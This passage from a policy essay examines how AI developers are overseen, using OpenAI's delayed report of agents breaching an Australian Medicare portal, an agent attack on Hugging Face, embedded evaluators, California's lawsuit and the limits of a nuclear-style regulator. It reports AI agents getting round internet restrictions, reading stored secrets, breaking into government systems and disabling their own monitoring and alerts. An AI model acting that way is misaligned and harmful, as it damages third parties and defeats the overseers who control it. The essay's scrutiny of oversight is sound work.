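| OpenAI has documented the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 5 |
| Minister's staff inform the prime minister's office | 19 September | 4 |
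| OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 6 October | 17 |

The first delay is easier to excuse than OpenAI's silence afterwards. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and might never have found it without that review. But the portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about the weakness, and OpenAI said nothing for 29 of them. Anyone else who discovered the weakness in that time could have used it too.

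OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They sent the notice to an address that Services Australia used for security tips from the public. It is understandable that OpenAI wanted to check the facts, since a false alarm wastes an agency's time, but it could have sent a two-sentence warning and followed up with the details, and Kwon accepted that it should have.

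The Australian government was slow as well. Its staff took about a day and a half to notice the email and several more days to confirm the weakness. They rated the impact low. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to check the system, but such an agreement would also have let the government decide when citizens learned of its weak security.

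Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. This is the most worrying fact in the case for anyone who hopes to rely on a regulator. A nuclear inspector who distrusts an operator can measure radiation outside the fence, but the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach.

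Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests and would notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, a large improvement on the 83 days the Medicare notice had taken. But this was one case, described by the company itself, and the agent had got into a government system despite the new precautions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

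### Pauses, a withheld release and public reports

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the main model responsible and delayed its largest training runs. In September, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

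These pauses are evidence of competence because they show that managers will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, even in a fierce race. But a company usually pauses because its earlier precautions have failed, so a pause can be the right decision and still count as evidence against the company's competence.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of competence, because the company acted before the public used the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. However, withholding a model from customers does not make it safe for the company to use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during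 internal use, often long before a release. For example, an internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also published a long technical report on the attack. In it, the company disclosed much that a company would prefer to hide, including that its agents had read 956 stored secrets on its own systems and that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. This candour counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company chose what to publish, so outsiders needed to check whether it had left out anything important.

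Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit tried to assess OpenAI independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this criticism comes largely from the investigators themselves. Their report is useful because people outside OpenAI wrote it, but readers can't tell from it whether they found every serious problem.

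The number of incidents developers report is a poor basis for comparing them. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. A developer that has reported no incidents may have safer agents, or it may have searched less. Until developers search in comparable ways, ranking them by incidents would mainly penalize those that search most thoroughly.

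### Who checks the developers

In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six technology companies agreed to independent assessment. The accord is voluntary and has no legal sanction.

Anthropic had started to carry out its promise by 15 October. It provided six METR staff members with laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how a model works. UA.News' *Anthropic grants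 six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company has created three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. It also hired and directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own the company's shares, but a consultant without shares can still hope for more contracts. METR's reports would therefore give the public better grounds for confidence than Accenture's, even if the two teams were equally skilled. Anthropic has discussed trials in which non-profits would pay their own costs, which would remove one source of pressure.

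OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admitted four organisations:

- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.
- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers.
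- Transluce would spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if other employees approach them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment.

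These limits could matter when an employee reports a problem. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager ordered her to ignore an alarm. Under a rule about employees' statements, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but readers might still not learn about the alarm. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours. Apollo can sometimes establish the claim by finding a record of the order, but this is little help to an employee whose warning left no record.

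Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme was worth having but did not meet Altman's promise. He is right on both points. Apollo can disclose unfavourable findings, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits on its work as essential. This is more open than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which keeps its ratings confidential. But Apollo's evaluators could speak only to approved OpenAI staff, whose messages they could not read, and most employees would struggle to do their jobs under those restrictions.

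Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. Inspectors in both settings can see a great deal, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, and their agency can punish it. METR can embarrass Anthropic with a critical report but can't order it to stop training a model. Outside evaluators can supply evidence for a vigilant regulator to act on, but they are a poor substitute for that regulator.

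### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used legal powers that the evaluators lack. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November, accusing it of misleading people about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replies that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

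The suit is some evidence of vigilance because California has a strong financial reason to leave the industry alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Japan's government has a similar conflict of interest over TEPCO, whose earnings it needs. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But he acted after the harm, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse to license a reactor before it runs.

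The case also shows how little a regulator may be able to find out. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. The company told the state that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing but, according to Bonta's office, did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has ruled on either account.

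If the state won, the fines could be trivial. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both OpenAI defendants liable, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than OpenAI said it was spending each day searching its records. A judge could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. The larger threats to OpenAI are a court order that restricts its testing and the loss of profits.

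The state's case may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, so a rival that has reported none may conclude that it is safer to stay silent. A duty to report would reduce the advantage of silence, provided regulators could detect and punish companies that hid incidents. The Australian government is considering such a duty, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it.

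### Powers on paper

The main arrangements for checking AI developers give outsiders very different powers.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can see | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including its source code | Withdrawal of the model, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
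| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | What each company agrees to show | None in law |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR staff | Much of what Anthropic's risk teams can see | A critical public report |
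| OpenAI's programme | Four outside organisations | Selected models, records and staff | A critical public report, with possible redactions |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. The Commission is also publicly funded, so its inspectors do not depend on developers for business. But by December it had held these powers for only four months, and investigating a complex model could easily take longer, so a lack of fines by then would not show that it was timid.

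The European rules also fit the Hugging Face attack poorly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. The main model behind the attack was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the Commission might have had less power over it than over one on the market.

New York's law, which focuses on reporting, will require large developers to tell the state about a serious safety incident within 72 hours. If such a rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by mid-August instead of waiting until 10 September. But a small breach of a statistics portal may not count as serious under the law, and the rule does not help with incidents the developer never discovers.

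Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company keeps proper records, tests its alarms and corrects past faults, but an annual audit will often come too late to prevent a particular accident. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted about two and a half days, and the agents responsible came from a model that had begun training only a month or two earlier. The usefulness of audits will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, who will have a reason to be lenient if a developer can replace them for being strict.

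Californian legislators have proposed two ways to regulate private checks on AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. These bodies could hire specialists more easily than a government can, but they might lower their standards to attract customers, and the legal protection would make a lax certificate more valuable. The attorney general would therefore have to withdraw approval from weak certifiers. AB 1405, from the same year, would set up a state register of AI auditors and let people report their misconduct. The register would help a regulator identify bad auditors, but another law would have to make developers hire good ones.

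### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who want strong AI regulators often use nuclear power as a model, but a nuclear regulator has several advantages over an AI regulator, starting with an agreed way to measure danger. Engineers can measure the radiation dose a worker receives and estimate the chance that a reactor's core will melt. They argue about the estimates but know what they are estimating. Nobody has an equivalent measure of the danger from an AI agent.

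Even a simple accident rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI searched two billion runs and found 80 losses of control, or one in 25 million. This low rate could be misleading because the attack on Hugging Face may count as just one of the 80, although it involved hundreds of agents. The agents also shared what they discovered, so one failure made others more likely. And the rate would include only the failures that OpenAI detected. According to the Associated Press, the company disclosed in October that some of its agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

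Nuclear regulators can also learn from experience more easily. An American reactor's first licence normally lasts 40 years, and inspectors who find a fault at one plant can check others of the same type for it. An AI developer may replace a model within months. By the time Apollo finishes its four months at OpenAI, the company may be training a model with different weaknesses.

In this respect AI is more like nuclear power in the late 1950s than nuclear power today. Regulators then had few working reactors to study, and insurers had almost no accidents to base their prices on. But governments had largely invented nuclear technology, and the American regulator could call on experts at government laboratories. By contrast, private companies developed the most advanced AI systems and employ many of the people who understand them best, so a state official who wants to know why an AI agent attacked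 a website may have to ask the company that built it.

Researchers can investigate the cause of an AI failure by running the same model again in a safe copy of the original situation, which nobody can do with a reactor accident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to do this, and to interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such experiments could reveal more about a failure than years of operating records. However, they are possible only if the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it, so a law would have to require both.

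The comparison with nuclear power is therefore a good guide to the institutions AI needs, including an independent regulator, compulsory reports and inspectors with legal powers. But those institutions cannot promise as much about AI as they can about reactors. A nuclear regulator can compare a reactor with a safety standard that engineers have tested for decades, whereas an AI regulator that declared a model safe would be relying on much newer and less reliable tests.

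### Judging conduct before the product

Supporters of the confidence view can reply that people don't need technical knowledge to judge the conduct of an AI developer, just as they don't for a nuclear operator. People can ask, for example, whether staff stopped a test when an alarm sounded, how soon the company told its victims, or whether outside investigators could publish unfavorable findings. Apollo Research makes the related point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model itself.

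This reply is strong because most of the failures of 2026 were ordinary. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, one team did not understand what another had learned, and somebody sent an urgent warning to a general inbox. A regulator could write rules against all of these without waiting for a science of AI safety. For example, it could require a developer to name a person with the power to stop any test, and hold surprise drills to see whether that person used it.

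By that standard, OpenAI gave the public limited grounds for confidence in 2026. It was slow to detect its agents' attacks and to warn the Australian government, and it offered evaluators less access than it had promised. But it also admitted faults, paid for a large search of its records, and told New South Wales about a breach within two days. If it reports several more incidents as quickly, and outside investigators confirm that it is not missing others, people will have reason for more confidence in how it responds. Anthropic's agreement with METR is the better safeguard as written, but outsiders cannot tell how well it works until METR publishes some unwelcome findings.

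A developer's good conduct can't show that its model is safe. A careful and honest company might still build a system that nobody knows how to control. Its honesty would then be a reason to believe its warnings. If it reported that its agents could switch off their own monitoring, the public would have good grounds to want the agents stopped.
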